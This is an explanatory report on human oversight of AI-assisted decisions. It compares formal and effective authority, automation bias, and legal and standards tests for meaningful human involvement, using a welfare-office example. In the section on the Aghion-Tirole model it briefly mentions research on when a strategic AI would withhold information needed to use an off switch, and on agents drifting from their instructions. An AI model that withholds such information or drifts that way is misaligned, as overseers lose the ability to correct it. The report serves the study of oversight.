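# Human authority over AI-assisted decisions: how it is defined, what evidence supports it and how to validate it

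## What it means to have the final say over an AI-assisted decision

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system supplies a recommendation, score, ranking or summary, and a person then decides. Recruiters use shortlists this way, and credit officers use risk scores. Many laws, technical standards and company policies require the person to keep the final say, in the hope that they will catch the system's errors and can be held accountable for the result. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what "final say" means, and people use the phrase to mean several different things.

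For example, a benefits officer in a public welfare office might use an AI system to help process disability claims. For each claim, the system analyses the application and supporting documents, then shows her a recommendation to pay or refuse and a short summary of the grounds. She may open the full file but does not have to. She can accept or change the recommendation. The office pays nothing until she signs, and the letter to the claimant carries her name. She is the reviewer, the person who sees the AI's output and may accept or change it before the decision takes effect.

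Her office can truthfully tell a claimant that a human made the decision. But that does not show whether she could have recognized a bad recommendation, whether she has ever changed one, or whether her involvement benefits claimants.

### Authority and its neighbours

Authority is the right to make or change a decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, ties authority to particular actions, so a person may have permission to approve something without permission to redirect or stop it. The officer can approve or refuse a single claim, but she probably cannot change the score at which the system starts recommending refusal, and she certainly cannot switch the system off for the whole office.

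Control is influence over what happens. An officer who has full authority over claims but only ninety seconds to review each one has little control. The engineer who sets the refusal threshold has a great deal of control, even without authority over any claim.

Responsibility for a decision includes a duty beforehand, in this case to examine claims with care, and having to answer afterwards for what happened. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a strict version of the second part for people who deploy AI agents, on which they owe an explanation whether or not they were at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Accountability is the institutional side of this obligation, in which a tribunal or an auditor can demand the explanation from a particular person and attach consequences to it.

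The main concern is that people may be held accountable for decisions they don't control. Tony Bader, in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), observes that a final signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. Zhu, in *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making*, a slide deck from Australia's national science agency, lists "named person, but no real control" as one form of merely procedural oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe an illusion of human control that arises when an organisation gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do it. A sensible rule is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they are able to use. The welfare office breaks this rule if it gives the officer ninety seconds per claim and then disciplines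 her for the errors.

### Formal and effective authority

Economists distinguished the right to decide from actual influence well before anyone applied the distinction to AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. For example, shareholders formally control a board that top executives may dominate, and those executives often approve their divisions' proposals without scrutiny. Effective authority, the more common term in writing on AI, means much the same as real authority. It requires information, time, skill and the freedom to disagree.

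Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who advises her. They face several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one would do real damage, so a blind pick is worse than doing nothing. The principal puts in some effort and with probability E learns everything about the projects; otherwise she learns nothing. The agent does the same and succeeds with probability e. Three things can then happen:

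- The principal is informed. She picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent recommends. This happens in a share E of cases.
- The principal is uninformed and the agent is informed. She accepts his recommendation. This happens in a share (1 − E)e of cases.
- Neither is informed, and nothing gets done.

In the middle case, the agent has real authority but no formal authority. The principal accepts the agent's recommendation because she knows nothing and would do worse by choosing for herself.

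In this case, the officer is the principal and the AI is the agent. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that she works out the right answer herself on 10% of claims (E = 0.1) and the AI has a sound basis for its recommendation on 95% (e = 0.95). She has formal authority over every claim, but the AI's recommendation determines the outcome of 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of them. She settles 10% herself, and neither she nor the AI has the answer on the remaining 4.5%.

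Whether that is bad for the principal depends, in the model, on α, which measures how well the agent's preferred choice serves her. If her own best project is worth B to her, the agent's favourite is worth αB on average, so her expected benefit is EB + (1 − E)eαB, before subtracting the effort she puts in. If α is 0.99, she loses less than 1% of B by deferring on those 85.5% of cases. If α is 0.6, she loses 34%. The agent settles the same share of cases in both, so that share alone doesn't show whether the decisions are good.

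In the model, the principal checks until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit, (1 − αe)B, which shrinks as the adviser improves. With α held at 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that benefit from 0.6B to 0.24B. Overload also reduces checking. If a principal divides her attention among many matters and the quality of the advice stays fixed, doubling the number of matters halves E for each. For the officer, E falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the share of claims that the AI settles rises to about 90%. Aghion and Tirole show that urgency has a similar effect, because a principal with a short deadline makes only a cursory investigation.

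For these results, the most important difference between an AI system and a human adviser is that the system may not indicate when it lacks the answer. An uninformed agent in the model prefers to admit ignorance, because a blind pick could hurt him too, and this is partly why the principal could safely rubber-stamp his recommendations. The officer's system prints a recommendation on every claim unless its designers have built in a way to abstain. On the 4.5% of claims where neither she nor the system has the answer, she therefore sees a recommendation that looks like all the others. If she accepts those too, the AI's recommendations decide 90% of claims, and one in twenty of the recommendations she accepts has no sound basis.

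A second difference concerns effort. Aghion and Tirole find that a principal who loses control gains something in return, because an agent who expects to be overruled less often works harder to inform himself. The officer's system does not become more accurate when she stops checking it, and it may get worse if the office uses her corrections to retrain it.

Incentives do not carry over either. Baum and colleagues keep the vocabulary of delegation but drop the assumption that the agent has interests which pay or promotion could align. They replace it with misalignment and behavioural drift, meaning dispositions that depart from what the principal laid down. They also point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters and correct him in conversation, but cannot reliably do this with an AI agent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) is somewhat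 at odds with this view. It uses the Aghion-Tirole model to ask when a strategic AI would have reason to share or withhold the information a person needs to use an off switch. That question applies to systems much more strategic than a claims recommender.

Finally, the model treats the principal's knowledge and the agent's as separate, but much of what the officer knows about a claim may come from the AI's summary. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the same theory to AI decision support, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If so, the AI partly decides some of the 10% of claims that the officer seems to decide herself, and the 85.5% figure is too low.

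### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents usually describe human authority in terms of loops rather than probabilities of being informed. The European Union's expert group on AI defined three terms in 2019, and *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces its wording for two of them. Human in the loop means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group conceded is often neither possible nor desirable. Human on the loop means that a human can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. Human in command, as the law firm Pinsent Masons paraphrases it, is the ability to oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it, including the ability to override it or not use it at all.

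The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), says these labels are not equivalent, but in practice their meanings overlap. Pinsent Masons defines "in the loop" as intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle, which differs from intervening in every decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) say in *AI and Human Oversight* that a human in command has the final say, yet their examples for "in command" and "in the loop" both feature a researcher who reviews an AI's output for a clinical trial.

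Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, she is in the loop, and they call her a gate. If the decision goes ahead but she could have stopped or changed it, she is on the loop, and they call her a switch. The benefits officer is a gate because no claim proceeds without her signature. She would be a switch if payments and refusals went out automatically after two days unless she objected. The head of the office, who decides that the system may handle renewals but not first claims, is in command.

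An older scheme grades how much the machine does rather than the human's position in the process. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. On its ten-point scale for decisions, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human. The officer's claims are at level 5. Grading each function separately is useful here because her office has also automated most of the analysis, which isn't clear from "level 5" alone.

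Baum and Laux point out that the step from 5 to 6 changes the kind of control a person has, from a gate to a switch, although the scale treats it as just one more increment. The step also looks like a loss of human authority, but it need not be one in practice. They argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection than a perfunctory one in the loop, and that someone who approves every decision without real judgement is not overseeing anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their distinction and reaches the same conclusion about approval given as a matter of routine.

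All of these terms describe where a person stands in a process, but not what she can do there. Suppose two officers at level 5 are both in the loop, but one has twenty minutes and the whole file, while the other has ninety seconds and the AI's summary. The same terms apply equally well to both. Baum and Laux address part of this gap with a second dimension, which is whether a person forms her judgement independently of the system or through the system's own representations. An officer who knows a claim only from the summary is closer to the second case, and is a poor independent check.

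### Automation bias

Time and access are not enough to give a person the final say, because people sometimes follow a machine even when evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, the system fails to flag a problem and the person fails to notice it, as when the AI and the officer both overlook a second income. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction, as when the AI recommends refusal for lack of medical evidence and the officer signs the refusal even though the consultant's letter is in the file.

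This differs from the deference in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the principal follows the advice because she has no better information, whereas the biased officer has the letter. The two look alike from outside. A high rate of agreement with the AI could result from either, or from the AI usually being right. People can also make the opposite mistake, which Zhu calls automation aversion, and reject recommendations they would have done better to accept.

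Automation bias, a concept from psychology, now appears in legislation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the EU's requirement that providers of high-risk systems enable awareness of the bias. Awareness may not help much. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that another common remedy, giving people explanations or confidence scores, has not reliably improved joint performance.

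### Four claims a framework can make

A statement in a law, standard or company policy that a human is in charge may mean any of four things. This four-way division is the report's own and does not come from a statute or the research literature.

| Claim | What it means for the officer | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | She holds the right to decide each claim | A delegation order that names her; logs showing that no claim takes effect before she signs |
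| Capacity | She can judge a recommendation and overrule it | Access to the full file; enough time to read it; relevant training; overrides that stand and do not count against her |
| Exercise | She does overrule the AI when there is reason to | Her decisions on claims where the AI was wrong, set beside those where it was right |
| Outcome | Decisions are better or safer because she has the final say | A comparison of errors and harm with her review and without it |

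*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of capacity. It says an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power rules out what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. The officer has a pseudo-option if her supervisor's software quietly restores the AI's recommendation whenever she changes it. Self-control includes attention as well as willpower, since some monitoring jobs are so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Fitting intentions have more to do with whether the overseer exercises her capacity than with whether she has it. An officer who could catch a wrong refusal but cares only about clearing the queue has the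 capacity and will not use it.

The exercise of authority is hard to observe. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their agents, but warn that agents who expect to be overruled will not put their favourite project forward. With an AI, the difficulty lies more with the human. Baum and Laux note that watching without intervening does not change the individual decision, although it is a large part of good oversight. An officer who reads the whole file and agrees with the AI signs the same decision as one who never opened it, so their records differ only on claims where the AI was wrong.

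Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce harm: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine so well that together they outperform either alone. Sterz and colleagues instead call an overseer effective if the overseer meets their four conditions. Although the two papers share authors, "effective oversight" is a claim about outcomes in the first and mostly a claim about the overseer's capacity in the second, so a policy that promises effective oversight could mean either.

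None of the four claims guarantees the next. The officer may have the right to decide but not the time, or have the time but defer to the AI anyway. She may overrule the AI often and correct some bad refusals, but also reject enough good recommendations that claimants end up no better off. An office can make the assignment claim true by issuing an order, but the order is not evidence for the other three claims, which depend on how the officer, the system and the office actually behave.

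## How laws define human involvement in a decision

Most laws on automated decisions require more than an order naming the benefits officer. They also describe what she must understand and be able to change, so they cover the capacity claim as well as the assignment claim. None of the main examples requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch the AI's errors.

The laws differ most in what happens when a person's involvement meets the legal definition. In the UK and California, the decision then falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, all of the organisation's obligations still apply, because providing a competent human is itself one of them.

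### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its rules on human oversight apply to the high-risk ones. These include systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits, so the officer's system would almost certainly count as high-risk. The two main provisions are on the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages. Article 14 covers the system's design and applies to the provider, the organisation that supplies the system. Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, which here is the welfare office.

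Under Article 14(4), the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
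- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

For the officer, point (a) might mean a warning that the system misreads scanned hospital letters. Point (d) means at least a working field where she can replace "refuse" with "pay". She can't halt the system for the whole office, so someone else would have to have the ability in point (e). Article 14 seems to permit this, since it refers to overseers in the plural and does not require one person to have all five abilities.

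All five points concern what people are able to do. As Article 14(4) is worded, a provider could comply even if no overseer ever overrode anything. Article 14(2) names harm reduction as the aim of oversight but does not require anyone to demonstrate it. Article 14(1) is more open to interpretation because it requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A court could read "effectively" as requiring that oversight reduce harm, or only that overseers be capable.

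Article 14 requires a power to override, but neither it nor Article 26 specifies whose decision stands if a manager disagrees with the override. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. The provision does not specify what the authority covers, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. A welfare office could let an officer change a recommendation, let her supervisor change it back, and argue that it had complied. It could also assign oversight to a small team that monitors the system as a whole, with nobody reviewing individual claims.

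The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both people are therefore gates, in Baum and Laux's term, and a colleague who simply countersigns does not meet the requirement. However, there is a wide exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of damage. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement in these areas if it is deemed disproportionate.

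Deployers must keep the logs that the system generates, where they control them, for at least six months. Such a log could record that the officer opened the medical file and for how long, or only that she pressed "approve". Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. A claimant would therefore learn of the AI's role, but not necessarily how much the officer contributed.

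None of these duties applies to the officer's office yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the welfare office installed its system in 2026 and never changed the design, it could wait until then.

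The Omnibus does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it softens a more general duty to promote AI literacy among staff, so organisations no longer have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. Overseers must still be competent, but Article 26(2) is now the main source of any standard for them. For AI in certain regulated products, the Commission may also limit requirements, including those in Article 14, where other EU law already gives equal or better protection.

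The Act does not define competence or set a minimum review time. Some of that detail may come from European standards, which are still in draft, and from further guidelines. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission promises later guidance on the obligations themselves.

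### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Data protection law already applies to the officer's claims. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

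Much depends on the word "solely", which Article 22 does not define. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes an automated decision as one taken "without meaningful human involvement". This is the usual reading, but the word "meaningful" comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, not from Article 22 itself. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

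In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against the ride-hailing company Uber for automatically suspending drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, says a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, and that Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed.

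The regulator found those decisions fully automated, so the fine is little guide to how much review would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had addressed that question more directly in April 2023, when it considered Uber's argument that its staff had reviewed the deactivation of several drivers. The court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had to substantiate the human's role, and a general statement that staff had looked at the cases was not enough.

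In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients, the lenders, made the decisions.

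The Court of Justice disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all bank loan applications. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's act counted as the decision, the lender would have to explain it to the applicant but usually couldn't, and the agency, which knew how the score worked, would have no duty to explain.

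After the SCHUFA ruling, a person's signature at the end of a process no longer proves that a human made the decision. If the officer draws strongly on the AI's recommendation, a claimant could plausibly argue that the recommendation was itself the decision and that a machine made it. The argument might fail, because SCHUFA was a separate company, whereas the welfare office runs the system itself and can be asked to explain it. The gap in legal protection that worried the court is therefore narrower here.

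"Draws strongly" is also the closest of these tests to the exercise claim, because it concerns how people actually use the output. But it doesn't measure the same thing, since people may agree closely with a system only because it is usually right. The court set no percentage and did not explain how to tell justified reliance from blind deference, and Article 22 does not require records that would help distinguish them.

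### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK GDPR now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This definition is part of Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations have more freedom than before to make such decisions, but for significant ones they must give people information about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

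The statute does not spell out what makes involvement meaningful, beyond an instruction to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Article 22D allows a minister to make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count. In the meantime, the fullest account comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft dated 31 March, a person whose involvement is meaningful should:

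- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, so the ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks. If an office processes 2,000 claims and a manager carefully checks 100 of them, the other 1,900 have had no human involvement. Typing in the data does not count as involvement either, nor does designing the system, because that happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular claimant.

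The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. In one of the draft's examples, a bank sets credit limits automatically, and a person reviews a case only if the customer complains. The ICO treats these decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement, even though a later review can correct an error.

The draft also advises organisations to record how the human was involved. This goes further than the AI Act's requirement to keep system logs, because it covers the person's contribution. But the ICO does not specify what the record should contain, so a lenient inspector might accept an entry as brief as "Officer reviewed and agreed".

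Another of the ICO's examples has the same weakness. A clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data, then issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, which seems reasonable for simple attendance data. But the ICO does not say whether the manager asked the employee about the lateness or had ever declined to issue a warning, so an employer could follow the example with a manager who approves every flag.

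This guidance is not yet final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as out for consultation and adds that it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance in this area as "forthcoming" on 13 November. The five criteria therefore show how the ICO is inclined to read the statute, but courts may read it differently.

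### California's three-part test

California's test is part of regulations that the state's privacy regulator completed in 2025. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making when a business makes a significant decision about someone, such as on lending, housing or employment. "Substantially" means that the business uses the technology's output to make the decision without human involvement. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

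A human reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses that output along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis. If she meets all three conditions, the business does not have to give notice before using the technology, offer an opt-out or answer requests for information about how it was used.

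The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which responds to public comments, shows that the wording was contested from both sides. Some commenters wanted the test to require enough time and resources as well as authority. They pointed to automation bias and warned that companies would have "immense discretion" over how little involvement was enough. The agency declined to add the words because, it said, a reviewer cannot analyse the output without enough time and resources. On that reading, a business already fails the test if it gives its credit officers ninety seconds for an analysis that takes ten minutes, but the requirement would be easier to enforce if the regulation stated it explicitly.

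Other commenters wanted a lighter test, under which the reviewer would need the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate but would not have to review each one. The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected this too, though it confirmed that the reviewer need not go through all available information. California and the ICO therefore agree that having a competent person somewhere in the organisation is not enough to count as human involvement.

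The agency also calls its definition a "clear performance-based standard" and says that a business cannot use self-certification to avoid the rules. The description is fair in that the test depends on what the reviewer does and knows, not on her job title. But the regulation contains no measure of how well she performs, so a reviewer who analyses every output and misses every error would still count as involved.

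### Canada and the US military

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, comes closest to explicitly requiring that a human have the final say. It applies to systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A department first completes an impact assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels based on how serious and reversible its effects are likely to be. Systems at levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

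Article 14 of the AI Act leaves open who makes the final decision, whereas the directive assigns it to a human at the higher levels. The directive also calls for staff training, which becomes more demanding as the level rises, and for departments to document decisions and monitor the system's outcomes. However, a human who accepted every recommendation would still satisfy the final-decision rule. The directive identifies who has formal authority but provides much less detail about effective authority.

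The US Department of Defense uses vaguer wording for weapons. Its Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander may exercise it by deciding where, when and against what to use a system that then selects individual targets itself. The directive requires realistic testing of the weapon, including how operators work with it, but sets no minimum for how often human judgement must prevent a wrongful strike.

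### The tests side by side

The table leaves out the military directive, which concerns weapon design and command more than decisions on individual files. The UK column includes the ICO's draft guidance, and the GDPR column includes the authorities' guidelines.

| | EU AI Act | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR and ICO draft | California | Canada, levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named person** | Deployer must assign oversight to particular people | None | None, but a human must take part in each decision | None, but there must be a human reviewer | None, but a human must decide |
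| **Knowledge** | Competence and training; ability to interpret output and understand limits | Competence | Training in logic, outputs, limits and risks | How to interpret and use the output | Training, stricter at higher levels |
| **Power to change** | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | Makes the final decision |
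| **Timing** | While the system is in use; before any action on a biometric match | Not stated in the article | Before the decision takes effect, in every case | Implied, since analysis informs the decision | Last step before the decision |
| **Record** | System logs, at least six months | None in the article | Advised: how the human was involved | None in the test itself | Documentation of decisions |
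| **Proof of effect** | None | None | None, though review should have "actual impact" | None | None for the reviewer |

The ICO's phrase "actual impact" could eventually mean more than it does now. Taken literally, it would mean that an officer's review does not count as human involvement if she has agreed with the AI on every claim for two years. That would be unfair to her if the AI had been right every time. To apply the phrase, a regulator would need to know what she does when the AI's recommendation is wrong.

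### A way out of the rules or an extra duty

How much an employer gains from having a human reviewer depends on the law. In the UK and California, an organisation that can credibly claim meaningful human involvement does not have to provide, or pay for, the safeguards that apply to automated decisions. The organisation is also the first to judge whether its reviewers meet that test. It therefore has an incentive to claim involvement, and the easiest way to support the claim is to have someone sign the decision.

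A good argument for drawing the line this way is that a right to human review adds little if a competent person has really considered the claim. The California Privacy Protection Agency defends its rules as aimed at the higher-risk use, in which no human takes part. The exemption may also encourage businesses to hire real reviewers where they would otherwise have had none.

These rules depend on regulators being able to tell real reviewers from nominal ones. Commenters on California's rules claimed that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on automated hiring tools. If a nominal reviewer passes as a real one, the person affected may be worse off than with no reviewer, because an organisation that admits to full automation has to offer a human reviewer on request. General data protection rights and ordinary appeals apply in both cases, but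 they require the person affected to find the error.

Under the AI Act's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a human in the process cannot change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. Another firm, Freshfields, finds that the guidelines' examples consistently treat a system as high-risk where it materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, credit or benefits.

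A provider can still avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that its system's task, such as sorting incoming documents, is too minor to pose a significant risk. The provider must document that assessment, and authorities can ask to see it. A system that recommends paying or refusing a disability claim is unlikely to qualify for this exemption.

An added duty also creates a weaker temptation to meet it as cheaply as possible. Under the AI Act, a welfare office can save money by giving its officer a short course, a working override button and very little time, although it gains nothing by pretending that she decides alone. The requirement of "necessary support" in Article 26(2) could rule out such minimal compliance, but that will depend on guidelines and cases that don't exist yet.

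### The benefits officer under each test

Suppose again that one officer has twenty minutes and the whole file, while another has ninety seconds and usually reads only the AI's summary. Both are trained and can change the recommendation.

The officer with twenty minutes would probably pass every test. Under the ICO's draft, the other officer would probably fail the last criterion, because she rarely considers the data behind the recommendation, and perhaps the first as well. This is especially serious for disability claims because they contain health data, and UK law allows solely automated significant decisions that use such data only on narrow grounds. An office without explicit consent or a suitable contract would need a law that requires or authorises the decision, and a recognised condition of substantial public interest. If her review does not count, the office may have been making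 unlawful decisions as well as failing to offer the safeguards, so it has a strong reason to insist that her review counts.

The SCHUFA argument under the EU's GDPR also applies to the officer with ninety seconds, since in most cases she has little to rely on except the recommendation. The AI Act would eventually add a separate requirement that her office support her properly, which the office could fail to meet even if a court accepted that she had made the decision. The Californian rules would not apply to a public welfare office, but a credit officer at a Californian lender who worked the same way would struggle to show that she had analysed the relevant information. In a Canadian federal department, the final decision at level III would still count as the officer's own, however quickly she made it.

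The results change if the office stops requiring her approval and instead sends out payments and refusals after two days unless she objects. At level III, the Canadian rule would forbid the system's recommendation on any claim from taking effect without her. The ICO's draft would treat the decision on any claim she never opened as solely automated, even though she could have stopped it. The AI Act could still permit the arrangement, because Article 14 requires that she be able to override the output but does not require her to look at every claim.

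## How technical standards assign oversight and override duties

Technical standards are meant to supply details that the AI Act leaves out, such as how long a review should take and what makes an overseer competent. A requirement for how good the benefits officer must be at spotting a wrong refusal would probably appear in a standard, if anywhere. So far none of the main standards clearly sets one, although one European draft has a clause on testing for automation bias that might come close.

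### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Standards are usually voluntary. European standards bodies write harmonised European standards at the European Commission's request, to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. For the AI Act, most of this work is done by JTC 21, a joint committee that two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. Once they publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it matches the Act and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

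That citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden to public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity. A provider may still ignore the standard and show compliance another way.

Suppose an inspector doubts that the officer can oversee the system effectively from her screen. If there is no cited standard, the supplier has to argue from the wording of Article 14 that she can. A cited standard lets the supplier show instead that it followed the relevant clauses, and the inspector then has to show that they were not enough. A useless measure therefore does more damage in a harmonised standard than in ordinary guidance, because suppliers who adopt it gain legal protection.

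The presumption applies to requirements for the system itself, not to the deployer's duties under Article 26, so the welfare office could not use the supplier's compliance to show that its own officers are competent or have enough time.

### The draft European standard on human oversight

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 is meant to cover Article 14. In February 2026, the German engineering association VDE still expected oversight to share Part 1 of the series with logging and transparency (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026). By late May, Part 1 covered only logging, as iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* shows, and oversight had moved to Part 3. Germany's standards body published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Complying with it cannot create a presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC finish the standard and the Commission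 cites it.

Anyone can read the contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), but the clause texts are not public. DIN sells the draft from €105.20. During the comment period, people could also read it through national portals, such as the one for BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* in the UK. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not how strict its requirements are.

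According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It starts from risk. The provider identifies scenarios in which something could go wrong, then selects and documents oversight measures. Four of the headings in this part bear directly on whether a person can use her authority:

- **Reaction timeframe.** This presumably means how long a person has to act before harm occurs. No claim proceeds until the officer signs, so her timeframe depends on how long the office will let a claim wait. If refusals went out automatically after two days, it would be two days.
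- **Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention.** Some systems act too fast for anyone to step in. A bank's fraud filter, for example, may block a card payment in a fraction of a second.
- **Overload and conflict.** Overload is the problem of the officer with too many claims. "Conflict" could refer to disagreement between overseers, or to oversight competing with a person's other duties. If it includes disagreement, the draft may address a question that Articles 14 and 26 leave open, namely whose decision stands when a supervisor changes the officer's override.
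- **Review of oversight assignments.** An assignment that made sense for 20 claims a day may not make sense for 200, and people also change jobs.

The draft then sorts oversight measures into three categories. In retrospective review, someone examines what the system has already done. In alert-triggered intervention, someone steps in after a warning. In continuous monitoring, someone watches the system as it runs.

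None of these headings describes approving each recommendation before it takes effect, so it is unclear where the officer's work belongs. Her work might count as retrospective review if "retrospective" means after the system produces its output. If it means after the decision takes effect, a provider could choose a retrospective review measure that would not count as meaningful human involvement in the original decision under the ICO's draft guidance.

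A later clause covers four functions that let a person intervene. In the officer's case they might work as follows:

- **Disregard:** she decides the claim as if the system had made no recommendation.
- **Override:** she replaces "refuse" with "pay".
- **Reverse:** she cancels a refusal that has already gone out.
- **Safe state transition:** someone puts the system into a condition in which it can do no further harm, perhaps by sending every claim to manual processing.

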